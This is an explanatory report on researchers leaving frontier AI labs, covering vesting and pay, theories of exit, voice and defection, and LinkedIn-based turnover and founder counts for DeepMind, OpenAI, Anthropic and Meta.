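# Leaving AI Labs: Founding Startups, Quitting the Field and Becoming a Critic

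## What it means to leave an AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them for staff. Researchers leave these companies for rival labs, their own startups, universities, governments and charities, and occasionally for work unrelated to AI. Some write a note of thanks or say nothing publicly. Others publish their reasons, and a few accuse their employer, or the whole industry, of putting lives at risk. Job changes are routine in technology, but these departures attract unusual attention because few people can do the work and some of those who leave believe it is dangerous.

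### The work and the people who can do it

*California SB 53* (2025), which requires AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

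Few people have ever worked on a training run of that size, largely because few organisations can pay for one. Universities can teach the mathematics but cannot give students practice on such runs. Researchers at a lab propose changes to a model's design, data or training method, test them in smaller experiments, and argue over which to include in the next large run. Capabilities researchers try to make the models stronger, while safety researchers study how models go wrong and how people can keep control of them.

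*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports findings from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, under titles such as research scientist, research engineer and member of technical staff. It left out managers, executives and interns, and it may have missed people because it relied on public information. Only a small share of the people it tracked have the experience to train and improve the leading models.

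Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) uses a small example to explain why a lab can't make up for a lack of star researchers by hiring more people. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher would get insights from three of them, and a very good researcher would get insights from two. Adding more very good researchers helps little, since they tend to arrive at the same two insights and the lab has no computing power for extra experiments. A slight edge in judgement is therefore worth a great deal of money to the lab. Top researchers also know trade secrets, namely the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good measure of researcher quality, so a hundredfold gap in pay does not show a hundredfold gap in ability.

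### Salary, shares and the cliff

Labs pay their researchers a salary and company shares, and the shares are usually worth more. Many OpenAI salaries start above $200,000, and in 2025 its roughly 4,000 employees, including those who aren't researchers, received an average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Epoch AI estimates that the most sought-after researchers receive more than $30 million a year in total pay, compared with roughly $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher at a university. Anyone who returns to academia gives up most of their income.

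Employees come to own their granted shares over time, on a schedule called vesting. The cliff is the first date on which any shares vest. Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that startups usually use four years of vesting with a one-year cliff. Under that schedule, someone with a $4 million grant keeps none of it if they resign after eleven months, but keeps $1 million if they resign after twelve. For those who stay, the remaining $3 million typically vests in instalments over the next three years, and a person who leaves before the end normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

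The cliff exists to keep people from leaving early, but labs competing for researchers have been giving it up. The trade publication People Matters reported that OpenAI cut its cliff from a year to six months during 2025 and abolished it that December. Walker infers that the company now worries more about missing a good recruit than about losing one after six months with a considerable sum. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* that Google and Meta have offered some AI researchers vesting schedules that let them turn shares into cash within months. Anthropic still had a six-month cliff in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety that September after four months there. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his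 previous employer.

Shorter vesting cliffs make it cheaper for a new recruit to quit, whether they leave for a better offer or because of a guilty conscience.

### Two questions inside one word

The press often calls these departures defections, whether researchers are leaving a frontier lab or returning to one. Kahn and Goldman use "defections" and "defectors" for researchers who left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and went back to OpenAI. In *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) uses 叛逃, a Chinese word for defecting, to describe researchers who quit OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in several cases because they no longer trusted the companies' leaders.

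People who leave an AI lab differ in where they take their skills next and in what they say about their old employer. The two vary independently, and there are real examples of nearly every combination.

| Where the skill goes | Silent or friendly departure | Public criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | John Jumper, Google DeepMind to Anthropic, 2026 | Jan Leike, OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 |
| Own startup | Jeff Dean, Google to Discovery Loop, 2026 | Yann LeCun, Meta to AMI Labs, 2025 |
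| AI work outside the labs | Miles Brundage, OpenAI to independent policy research, 2024 | Dex Hunter-Torricke, Google DeepMind to campaigning for limits on the industry, 2025 |
| Work outside AI | No clear public example | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic to poetry, 2026 |

Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Nolan reports his move but no complaint from him. Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, wrote on resigning that safety had taken a back seat to products, and then took up similar work at Anthropic. Brundage later founded AVERI, an organisation for independent auditing of AI companies, which 不懂经 cites as an example of what people do after leaving. Hunter-Torricke was a communications executive, so DeepMind lost no research skill when he left. He told TIME that in his years of promoting technology companies he had "only told half the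 story". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* recounts that Sharma, a safety researcher, posted a two-page resignation letter with footnotes and a plan to study poetry. Years earlier, the university researcher Joseph Redmon had given up computer-vision work because of its military uses.

The empty cell probably reflects a lack of reporting more than a lack of such departures. A researcher who leaves AI to teach or raise children has no reason to announce it, and no new employer will publicize the hire.

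Many departures are hard to place in the table. When Thariq, who worked on Anthropic's coding tool, left in October 2026, he praised the company's mission and said he would take a break before starting something new, according to EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year*. His departure was friendly, but it was not yet known what he would work on next. Alex Turner's more critical departure is also hard to place. He resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. This explains why he left, but not whether he has stopped building advanced AI.

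A friendly farewell doesn't prove that someone left on good terms. Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted amicable farewells in the same week that Sharma resigned, but Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew counted all of these departures as "loud quitting" and said they shared an ethical concern, which fits Sharma much better than Wu or Ba.

People who leave can also criticise the industry rather than their employer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI (Fortune, 2026). He spoke about the technology more than about Google's conduct. A departure like his still counts here as a public resignation, meaning one announced with criticism of the employer or the industry. People can also criticise without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi,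 2026) reports that several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic, and that the labs' policies on what researchers may post online are largely permissive.

This report distinguishes between talent transfer and defection. In a talent transfer, the person leaves but goes on building advanced AI at a rival lab or a startup. In a defection, the person leaves and stops helping to build frontier AI, whether silently or as a public critic. The press uses "defection" more broadly, so some of the classifications here may seem odd at first. Leike and LeCun criticised their employers loudly, but their departures were talent transfers. Brundage defected, though he left on good terms. The researchers who returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines did not defect.

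### What a job move leaves alone

When Jumper moved from Google to Anthropic, the number of companies competing at the frontier and the number of people building frontier AI both stayed the same. This is the baseline for judging the other kinds of departure.

This is only a first approximation, because an ordinary move can still matter a good deal to the companies involved. The person brings knowledge of what the old lab tried and what failed. The old lab may lose more than that person's work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research depends on trust and stable teams, and that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. The same article describes researchers who choose an employer partly for its computing power. If better equipment helps them get more done, the field's output rises even though its headcount stays the same.

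Founding a company adds a competitor, and founders tend to take colleagues with them. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's more research-minded staff were setting up on their own and "bringing some of their friends with them". At first, the total labour going into advanced AI stays about the same but is spread over more firms. It may later grow if the new firm raises money that would not otherwise have gone into AI and uses it to train newcomers.

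Quitting the field is the only kind of departure that directly removes labour from it. How much it removes depends on who fills the vacancy. In Epoch AI's example, a lab that loses its star researcher and promotes a very good one goes from three insights to two, so it loses a third of the star's contribution. The loss is smaller still for someone who is easier to replace. Labs are also growing. By Zeki's count, OpenAI's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%, so one researcher of ordinary ability who resigns silently has almost no visible effect.

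A defector who wants to slow the labs down therefore has to do more than withdraw their own labour. They can try to persuade others, such as colleagues who might also leave, students who might decide not to apply, or legislators. They can also use their expertise outside the labs, as an auditor or government adviser, and so add to the much smaller effort of checking the labs' work.

### The awkward case of the startup

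A spin-out is a new company founded by former employees of an established firm in the same industry. Its founders can leave on good terms with their old employer. When Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, Google's chief executive wished them well in a message to staff, published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), and announced that Google would be a founding investor and cloud partner.

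Other founders leave because they object to something about their lab. Former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over the company's direction. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety, and then founded Safe Superintelligence. Kahn and Goldman report that he has said the new company might release no product until it achieves a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safer and more controllable. If he keeps to that, his startup will differ in substance from OpenAI, though it still employs scarce researchers to build very powerful AI.

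LeCun's objections were scientific and managerial. Fortune (2025) reported that he thinks Silicon Valley is "completely hypnotized" by the current kind of generative model, and that he went to Paris to pursue another approach. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he admitted that the published test results for Llama 4, Meta's flagship model, had been misleading. He also said that Meta's new AI chief had no experience of research, in remarks quoted by Ngo (2026) in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*. Meta still planned a partnership with his startup, though it declined to invest.

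Founding a startup can be a protest against one employer, but it is rarely a withdrawal from the field. A founder who left because the labs were racing one another seems to have added another competitor to the race. The founder may reply that a more careful competitor will make the others more cautious, but that is an empirical claim, and a founder's reasons for resigning can't settle it. Founders' stated motives also call for some caution, because founders have to explain to investors and recruits why their company should exist, and their old employer's failings are a convenient explanation.

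California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The requirement applies only above a revenue threshold, so a startup with little revenue and no wealthy affiliate is exempt even if it trains a model of the same size. A researcher who leaves a large lab over safety and founds a rival may therefore have lighter legal obligations, for a few years, than the company they left.

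For these reasons, it makes sense to count every startup that builds advanced AI as a talent transfer, whatever its founder says about the old employer, and to record any criticism separately.

### Contracts that limit the choice

A non-compete agreement, where a court will enforce it, bars a former employee from working for or founding a competitor for a set time. It doesn't restrict someone who leaves the field, for example to study poetry. A non-disparagement agreement bars a former employee from criticising the company, wherever they go next. 不懂经 notes that companies may let leavers keep their vested shares only if they sign one. A researcher who leaves without comment may therefore have no complaints, or may be keeping quiet to protect shares worth several million dollars.

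## Theories of leaving and what they predict

Theories of leaving suggest which facts would help explain why a particular researcher left a lab, or kept quiet about it, but they can't settle the question. Economists and sociologists developed them by studying railways, law firms, convents and new religions, so the theories need some adjustment to fit AI labs.

### Leaving or complaining

In the 1960s Nigeria's railways faced growing competition from trucks, yet their service stayed bad. The economist Albert Hirschman built a general theory on this puzzle in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving an organisation exit, and complaining in order to change it voice. In standard economic theory, exit disciplines a bad supplier because the lost revenue pushes managers to improve. But the Nigerian state covered the railway's losses, so the managers had little to fear. The customers who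 switched to trucks were also the ones who minded bad service most, and who would have complained most if they had had no alternative.

Hirschman thought it was common for the people who care most about quality to be the first to notice a decline, the best at complaining about it, and the first to leave when something better is available. After they leave, the complaints come from people who care less or know less. In an AI lab, a researcher who objects to shortened safety testing might have a standing offer from a rival. If they take it, they won't be part of the lab's next argument about testing.

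Easy exit can also strengthen voice, because leaders have more reason to heed a complaint when the person making it might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit and voice as a bargaining problem. Both sides lose when members leave, and leaders can prevent this by choosing a policy that members will accept. Using voice also burdens members, but it gives them a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves.

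In an invented case, leaving would cost a researcher $2 million in unvested shares and cost the lab $4 million in lost work, so together they save $6 million if the researcher stays. Leaders who set policy alone will concede just enough to keep the researcher, and the lab keeps the whole saving. A researcher with a say in policy might get half of it, so getting that say would be worth up to $3 million in effort. If shares instead vested so quickly that leaving cost the researcher nothing, the leaders would have to concede $2 million more to keep even a researcher with no say, but the joint saving would fall to $4 million and half of it would be only $2 million. When leaving costs researchers less, they are treated better but have less reason to organise.

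All of this assumes that leaders want people to stay. Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, objects that managers may be glad to see their most troublesome people go, and that leaders can't tell from a count of leavers why people left. Hirschman knew that managers could find exit comfortable, as the railway's managers did. The second objection is harder to answer, because ten silent resignations look the same on a headcount whether the cause was pay, boredom or fear.

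Loyalty delays exit, which leaves time for voice, but it can also keep people quiet at first. Writing about immigrants to the United States, Hirschman argued that people who have given up a lot to join something are slow to admit doubts about it. Once they can no longer suppress those doubts, they push unusually hard for the place to live up to its image. This description fits a researcher who gave up tenure to help a lab make AI safe better than one who came for the shares, so the first should complain later and more forcefully. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society also draws on Hirschman for the idea that ideological groups tend to brand people who leave as defectors. If so, partings should be more bitter at labs with a strong sense of mission.

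Hirschman originally assumed that voice takes time and effort and that exit generally doesn't. He revised this view in a later essay, writing that the American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him that people sometimes value protest for its own sake. A researcher may therefore speak out without expecting to change the lab's policy.

### Harm that leaving doesn't escape

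Public goods such as clean air, and public harms such as pollution or war, affect everyone, whether or not they help to produce them. Hirschman pointed out that someone who leaves an organisation that produces such things stops contributing but goes on living with the results. A dissatisfied railway customer, by contrast, can hire a truck and forget about the railway. If frontier AI is as dangerous as some of its builders believe, a researcher who resigns to write poetry faces the same danger as before and has less influence over it.

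This is a reason to stay, and it gets stronger as the organisation gets worse, because there is more harm to prevent. Hirschman was wary of it, since someone who simply wants to keep a good job can use it to justify staying. He discussed the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside Lyndon Johnson's administration but did not resign. Their colleagues gave them the role of official dissenter, which eased the dissenters' consciences and made their objections easy to predict and discount. By accepting the role, they gave up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign publicly. A lab's safety researchers could end up in the same position.

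Public goods also affect what people do after they leave. Hirschman contrasted immigrants, who soon stop caring about the place they left, with émigrés, who fight it from outside. He wrote that the hippies dropped out of American society so conspicuously that their exit came close to voice. A public resignation similarly combines exit and voice. On this view, researchers who leave for better pay would behave like immigrants, and those who leave because they think the work endangers everyone would behave like émigrés.

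Jacob Coxon left Anthropic as an émigré would, but the support he got from colleagues who kept their jobs fits the theory less well. His exit may have encouraged voice among those who stayed.

### What a founder can take along

Hirschman had less to say about where people go next. The theory of complementary assets, which the economist David Teece set out in 1986 to explain why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions, is more useful here. An invention earns money only when combined with other assets, such as factories, a sales force or a service network, and whoever controls those assets can take most of the profit. EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner, lost the market within a few years to competitors better placed to sell and service medical equipment.

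*Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to employees. The employee's knowledge takes the place of the invention, and the complementary assets are whatever else the employee needs to be productive, including equipment, patents, contracts, the firm's reputation and the know-how of colleagues. The firm can keep most of the value if these assets matter a great deal and the employee can't take them along, but the employee can demand most of it if colleagues and customers would follow.

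The strongest employees should be less likely to leave, because firms pay them well to stay. Campbell and colleagues cite stockbrokers who could have taken 95% of their clients and business with them, but whose turnover was below 10%. High earners who do leave should be more likely to start a firm, because they are better at rebuilding what they need and because another established firm might frustrate them in the same way. Census data on US law firms supported both predictions.

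Fairchild Semiconductor, the ancestor of many Silicon Valley companies, began with this kind of frustration. Eight researchers at Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory disagreed with William Shockley about his technology. They tried voice first, asking the company's founder, Arnold Beckman, to replace him. When that failed, they turned to exit and offered themselves as a team to Shockley's rivals. They then realised that another established firm might hold them back too, and started their own.

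*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Ganco, 2013) helps explain why such people leave in groups. Ganco studied inventors at large American semiconductor companies between 1973 and 2003, comparing people at the same company in the same year. He called technical knowledge complex if changing one component affected how well the others worked. Inventors with more complex knowledge were less likely to join a rival and more likely to found a company. They were also more likely to move with co-inventors, especially to a startup. An established rival can't easily fit part of a complex technology into its own, whereas a new company can build around it. If this carries over to AI, researchers who understand how a whole training run fits together should be more likely to found companies than those who know one separable technique.

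### Computing power and famous names

This theory suits law firms because a lawyer's main complementary assets are people, who can also leave. Frontier researchers, however, depend on thousands of specialised chips that they don't own. Campbell and colleagues quote the economist Oliver Hart on the consequence: "Control over non-human assets leads to control over human assets".

A rough formula shows what changes when investors pay for the chips. Leaving risk aside, a researcher gains by founding a company when

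s × r × v > w

Here v is the value the researcher creates at the lab, r is the fraction of it they can recreate outside, s is the share of that recreated value they keep, and w is their pay at the lab.

Suppose that v is $50 million a year and w is $10 million. A researcher without investors keeps everything they produce, so s is 1, but they can afford so little computing power that r is only 0.05. They would make $2.5 million, so they stay, or move to another lab that has chips. Now suppose that investors trust the researcher's reputation enough to pay for a large cluster of chips in return for half the company. If this raises r to 0.6, the company produces $30 million and the founder's half is $15 million, which is $5 million more than they would make by staying. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why giving up half a company can be worthwhile.

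Before investors would pay for computing power in advance, r was close to zero for anyone who wanted to train a frontier model, however able they were. The theory predicts that researchers will then move between labs, and that those who start companies will mostly choose work that needs fewer chips. Once investors fund people on reputation, r rises sharply for well-known researchers but doesn't change for equally skilled engineers whom investors have never heard of, so new money should separate researchers by fame more than by ability.

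A lab can respond by raising pay (w). Today's very large pay packages are consistent with that, but labs would also offer them if they were only bidding against each other, so the packages are weak evidence for the theory.

Investors also have to keep paying. At a startup that could afford only two large experiments instead of ten, the star researcher in Epoch AI's example would get 0.6 of an insight instead of three. If the labs' budgets grow faster than the startup's, r falls again, and the founders and their staff have a reason to go back. The researchers who returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines may have done so partly for this reason. A founder can also remain dependent on whoever supplies the chips. Jeff Dean, for example, may still rely on Google's computers after leaving the company, because Google is his startup's cloud partner.

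Critics need hardly any of this. They take with them their knowledge of the lab and the standing they gained by working there. So a shortage of computing power should limit the number of startups but not the number of critics.

### How people come to leave

Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a sociologist and former nun, treated leaving as a process, whereas the economic theories treat it as a choice made at one moment. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988) she drew on interviews with 185 people, including former convicts, doctors, police officers and nuns, and found they had gone through similar stages. They began to doubt a role they had taken for granted, then looked for alternatives and weighed them. A turning point, often a particular event, settled the decision and gave them a way to explain it. Finally they had to create an "ex-role", a life as someone others still associated with the old position.

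If lab researchers leave in the same way, the event cited in a resignation letter is probably the turning point, and the doubts began earlier. Dated messages or interviews with colleagues could show whether someone like Alex Turner, who resigned over a Pentagon contract, had been uneasy for months beforehand.

Ebaugh's stages don't fit everyone. She concentrated on people who had chosen to leave. In *Role exit from home to homeless*, Breese and Feltey had to reorder her model to describe women who had lost their homes, and it may not fit a researcher whose lab pushes them out either. The eleven participants in *Coming out straight* did not follow the stages, although their change from a gay, lesbian or queer identity to a heterosexual one was voluntary. Interviews with people who left also can't show how many others had doubts, considered alternatives and stayed.

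### Whether to believe people who leave

The sociologist David Bromley was interested in people who leave an organisation that already has enemies. In *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), he argued that the role people can take after leaving depends on how closely the organisation's interests match those of the society around it.

| Type of organisation | Bromley's name for the leaver | What usually happens |
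|---|---|---|
| Allegiant: its interests largely agree with society's | Defector | The organisation handles the exit privately and can dismiss the person as a problem individual |
| Contestant: legitimate, but opponents and regulators challenge it | Whistleblower | The person testifies to a regulator about specific practices, as a matter of conscience |
| Subversive: society regards it as dangerous | Apostate | The person joins the organisation's opponents and tells a story of capture and escape |

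Bromley uses "defector" for someone who leaves a respected organisation without a public fight, and who may still work in the same field. He also uses "apostate" narrowly. Momen, who studied people who left the Baha'i community, notes that scholars in the 1980s applied the word to anyone who left a religion.

A frontier lab is closest to a contestant organisation, since it is a lawful business with regulators and organised critics. That could change if the public came to see the labs as a menace. A larger coalition would then be ready to welcome people who leave, and there would be more demand for stories about how bad things were inside.

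Bromley was sceptical about such stories but did not say they were all false. In a 1979 article, he and two colleagues called them "atrocity stories" and argued that their truth was often hard to check and in any case irrelevant, since they were interested in how opponents used the stories. In 1998 he added that people who leave a reviled group are under pressure to agree with its opponents on an acceptable explanation for having joined, and that a story of deception suits both sides. Kent and Swanson (2017), in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, recount that Bryan Wilson, a leading scholar of sects, went further and urged researchers and courts to reject former members' testimony altogether.

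The scepticism had some basis. In the 1970s, parents hired "deprogrammers" to remove their children from new religions, often by force, and argue them out of their beliefs. In 1975, 19-year-old Linda Epstein signed a statement denouncing the Hare Krishna movement after three nights with deprogrammers in Toronto. She rejoined the movement that December and later said she had signed under duress.

Kent and Swanson object that scholars used cases like this as an excuse not to check anything. Their main counterexample is Ann-Eliza Young, a former wife of the Mormon leader Brigham Young, who published an exposé in 1875. Bromley and his colleague Anson Shupe had grouped her book with other lurid attacks on religion. Modern historians cite it, and one agrees with her about the handcart migration of 1856, a disaster in which at least 220 Mormons died. Kent and Swanson also examined two court cases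 that set former members against current ones. They found that most of the former members' information was credible and that current members often lied. Two cases are enough to refute a blanket rule but too few to establish how reliable leavers are in general. Kent had a stake in the dispute, because other scholars had criticised him for using former members' accounts.

The sociologist Marybeth Ayella, whom Kent and Swanson quote with approval, took a more even-handed view. She held that the people around someone now shape that person's account, whether the person left or stayed. That seems right for AI labs. A leaver's new circle may be a campaign group, a rival lab or a set of investors. Someone who stays has colleagues to get along with and shares that may lose value if the lab's reputation suffers. If a leaver gives up shares in order to speak, that is some evidence that they are sincere,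 but not that their account is accurate. Documents can sometimes settle whether a lab skipped a test it had promised to run, but are less likely to settle whether its leaders care about safety.

The critics the public hears from may also be atypical of people who leave. Chryssides argues in *Moving Out* that the "career apostate", who writes and gives interviews about the experience, is only one of several types of ex-member. Bitter Winter, a magazine that sides with new religions, cites the sociologist Eileen Barker's finding that most members of the Unification Church left quietly and voluntarily within five years. If AI researchers are similar, counting the reasons given in public resignation letters will exaggerate how many leave on moral grounds.

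### Predictions

1. Researchers who resign over safety complained more inside the lab than similar colleagues who stayed, and internal complaints fall once they have gone. A lasting rise in complaints would count against Hirschman.
2. People who leave because they think the work endangers the public go on criticising it. People who leave over pay or computing power soon stop talking about their old employer.
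3. The best-paid researchers leave less often than others, but those who do leave are more likely to found companies.
4. When investors pay for computing power in advance, more researchers found frontier AI companies, and most of the increase comes from famous ones. When the money runs short, founders and their staff return to the labs.
5. Researchers whose work depends on many parts of a training run tend to leave in groups for startups. Those with a separable skill more often move alone to a rival.
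6. Researchers who resign over a particular event had doubts well before it happened.
7. Leavers who join a campaign give harsher accounts than people who left the same lab at the same time and joined nothing. If their checkable claims are also less accurate, Wilson's distrust gains support. If they are equally accurate, the evidence favours Kent and Swanson.

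## Employment records: where leavers go

Most researchers at AI labs keep a public career profile, usually on LinkedIn, that lists their employers, job titles and dates. Data companies collect millions of these profiles and track changes to them, so they can count departures that the press didn't report. Their figures show that most researchers who leave Google DeepMind go to another frontier lab. The figures for startups are much less reliable, and there seems to be no published count of people who quit AI altogether.

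### Where DeepMind's researchers went

The most detailed recent source is Zeki's August 2026 analysis of research and engineering staff. Nolan reports that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Together, these three rivals hired 60% of the leavers.

Zeki has published no breakdown of the other 40%. Some of them are surely still building advanced AI. DeepMind staff told Nolan that Microsoft had been recruiting aggressively, and other leavers founded startups. Others may have gone to universities, but probably not many, because researchers have been moving from universities to industry for years. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how companies have changed AI research, cites an estimate that 70% of new doctorate holders go directly into industry. That estimate covers people at the start of their careers,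 so it is only weak evidence about where experienced researchers go when they leave a lab.

By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. At least three of them, John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, went to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Ganco's study of semiconductor inventors suggests that people with such intertwined knowledge would leave together, as these three more or less did, but for a startup rather than an established rival. DeepMind may already have loosened the team's ties, since the Financial Times reported that July that it had reassigned most of the paper's authors over the preceding year. Some staff moved to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and it is unclear whether Zeki counts them as having left.

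Meta lost a larger share of a similar group. By August 2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing its Llama model still worked there, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). Researchers who write famous papers get more job offers than their colleagues, so neither count is a good guide to how often ordinary researchers leave.

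Zeki reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (models that handle images or sound as well as text), but its figures don't show this. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, and the two groups differ in size. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It would have had a net loss only if it hired fewer than about 1.2 people for each one who left.

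### From ratios to departure rates

Fortune (2026) recalled in June that DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. The ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026, which was not yet over when Zeki compiled its data. Zeki's ratios for 2025 were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

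A high ratio can mean that few people leave or that a great many join. Zeki's growth rates help to separate the two. Suppose OpenAI starts a year with 100 researchers and engineers and grows by 97%, Zeki's figure for its average annual growth since 2022. It ends the year with 197, so arrivals exceed departures by 97. There are 5.7 arrivals for each departure, which means that each departure comes with a net gain of 4.7 people. Dividing 97 by 4.7 gives about 21 departures, or 21% of the opening headcount. In general:

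departure rate = growth rate ÷ (arrivals per departure − 1)

Anthropic grew by 152% a year and had a ratio of 22, so the same calculation gives 152 ÷ 21, or about 7%.

Both results are rough. The growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. If OpenAI's growth had slowed to 60% by 2025, its departure rate would be about 13%. But if some leavers never updated their profiles, the true ratio is lower than 5.7 and the departure rate is higher. The rates also depend on which headcount is used, since some of the people who left had joined during the year. OpenAI lost about 14% of the average of its opening and closing headcounts, and Anthropic about 4%. Anthropic's departure rate is well below OpenAI's on any of these assumptions.

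DeepMind's drop to a 2 to 1 ratio of hires to departures is harder to interpret. Its research and engineering staff grew by an average of 27% a year. If it kept growing at that pace throughout, its departure rate rose from about 2.5% of opening headcount in 2023 to 27% in 2026. But the ratio would also have dropped to 2 to 1 if people had kept leaving at 2.5% a year and hiring had slowed until headcount grew by only 2.5%. The truth is probably between these two cases. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them, so it has been losing ground in recruitment as well as losing staff.

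### How long people stay

SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm of that name, instead measured how many employees stayed at each company for two years. It used the LinkedIn profiles of people hired at least two years earlier. The last column below converts its figures to a yearly loss, assuming people left at a steady rate.

| Company | Zeki: arrivals per departure | SignalFire: still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
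|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (mid-2023), about 2 (mid-2026) | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% | 20% |

Both sources put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI even though they measure different things, which makes that ranking more credible. They differ on the size of the gap and on DeepMind, partly because of timing. Jackson notes that the Anthropic employees in SignalFire's figure joined between 2021 and early 2023, so most of their first two years came before the bidding for researchers became as intense as it is now. SignalFire also counted all employees, not just researchers. Its Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately, so it mostly reflects people who aren't AI researchers.

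SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. If the firm compared numbers of people, some of the gap comes from the labs' sizes rather than from engineers' preferences. For example, if a lab with 1,000 engineers and a lab with 250 each lost 2% of their engineers to the other, twenty people would go one way and five the other, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both labs were equally likely to switch. A fast-growing company also has more vacancies to fill. SignalFire acknowledges that it expected some of the imbalance because DeepMind's staff is larger and has been there longer.

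SignalFire invests in AI companies and uses the same database to help the startups it backs hire people, so its reports also serve as advertisements. That is a reason to be careful with its explanations, such as its claim that Anthropic's culture keeps people there, which career profiles can't test. Zeki is also in the talent data business, and its announcements can be dramatic. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) declared that American dominance in AI was eroding fast as the best people took their skills elsewhere. Sixteen months later, Zeki's own figures showed three American companies taking 60% of DeepMind's leavers, though some of those people may still live in London.

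SignalFire (2026) has no new retention figures for the labs, but it puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at about 9%. By the rough calculation from Zeki's data, OpenAI loses researchers faster than that and Anthropic loses them more slowly. SignalFire also found that about one in six employees at the frontier labs works in recruitment and human resources, finance or law, which is another reason not to treat company-wide retention as a measure of how many researchers stay.

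Company-wide averages can hide many departures from one team. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed an open letter supporting Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board had just fired. A data company looked up 702 of the signers in September 2024 for Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* and found that only 41, about 6%, had left. But nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had left within several months, a former colleague told Fortune (2024). Fifteen people are about 2% of 770, so losing half of that team would barely change the company's average. The sample of signers also made OpenAI look more stable than it was, because many of the best-known leavers had never signed the letter.

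All these figures for Anthropic predate its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. That day, Palazzolo pointed out in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires. They could then afford to found a company or stop working, and a ratio from 2025 can't show how many will.

### Counting the founders

The best-known attempt to count founders comes from Evertrace, a company that sells data to investors. It searched company registers, patents, research grants and other public sources for former DeepMind staff. Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* (2026) reports that it found 112 who had started a company or appeared to be starting one. Seventy were in the United States and 28 in the United Kingdom.

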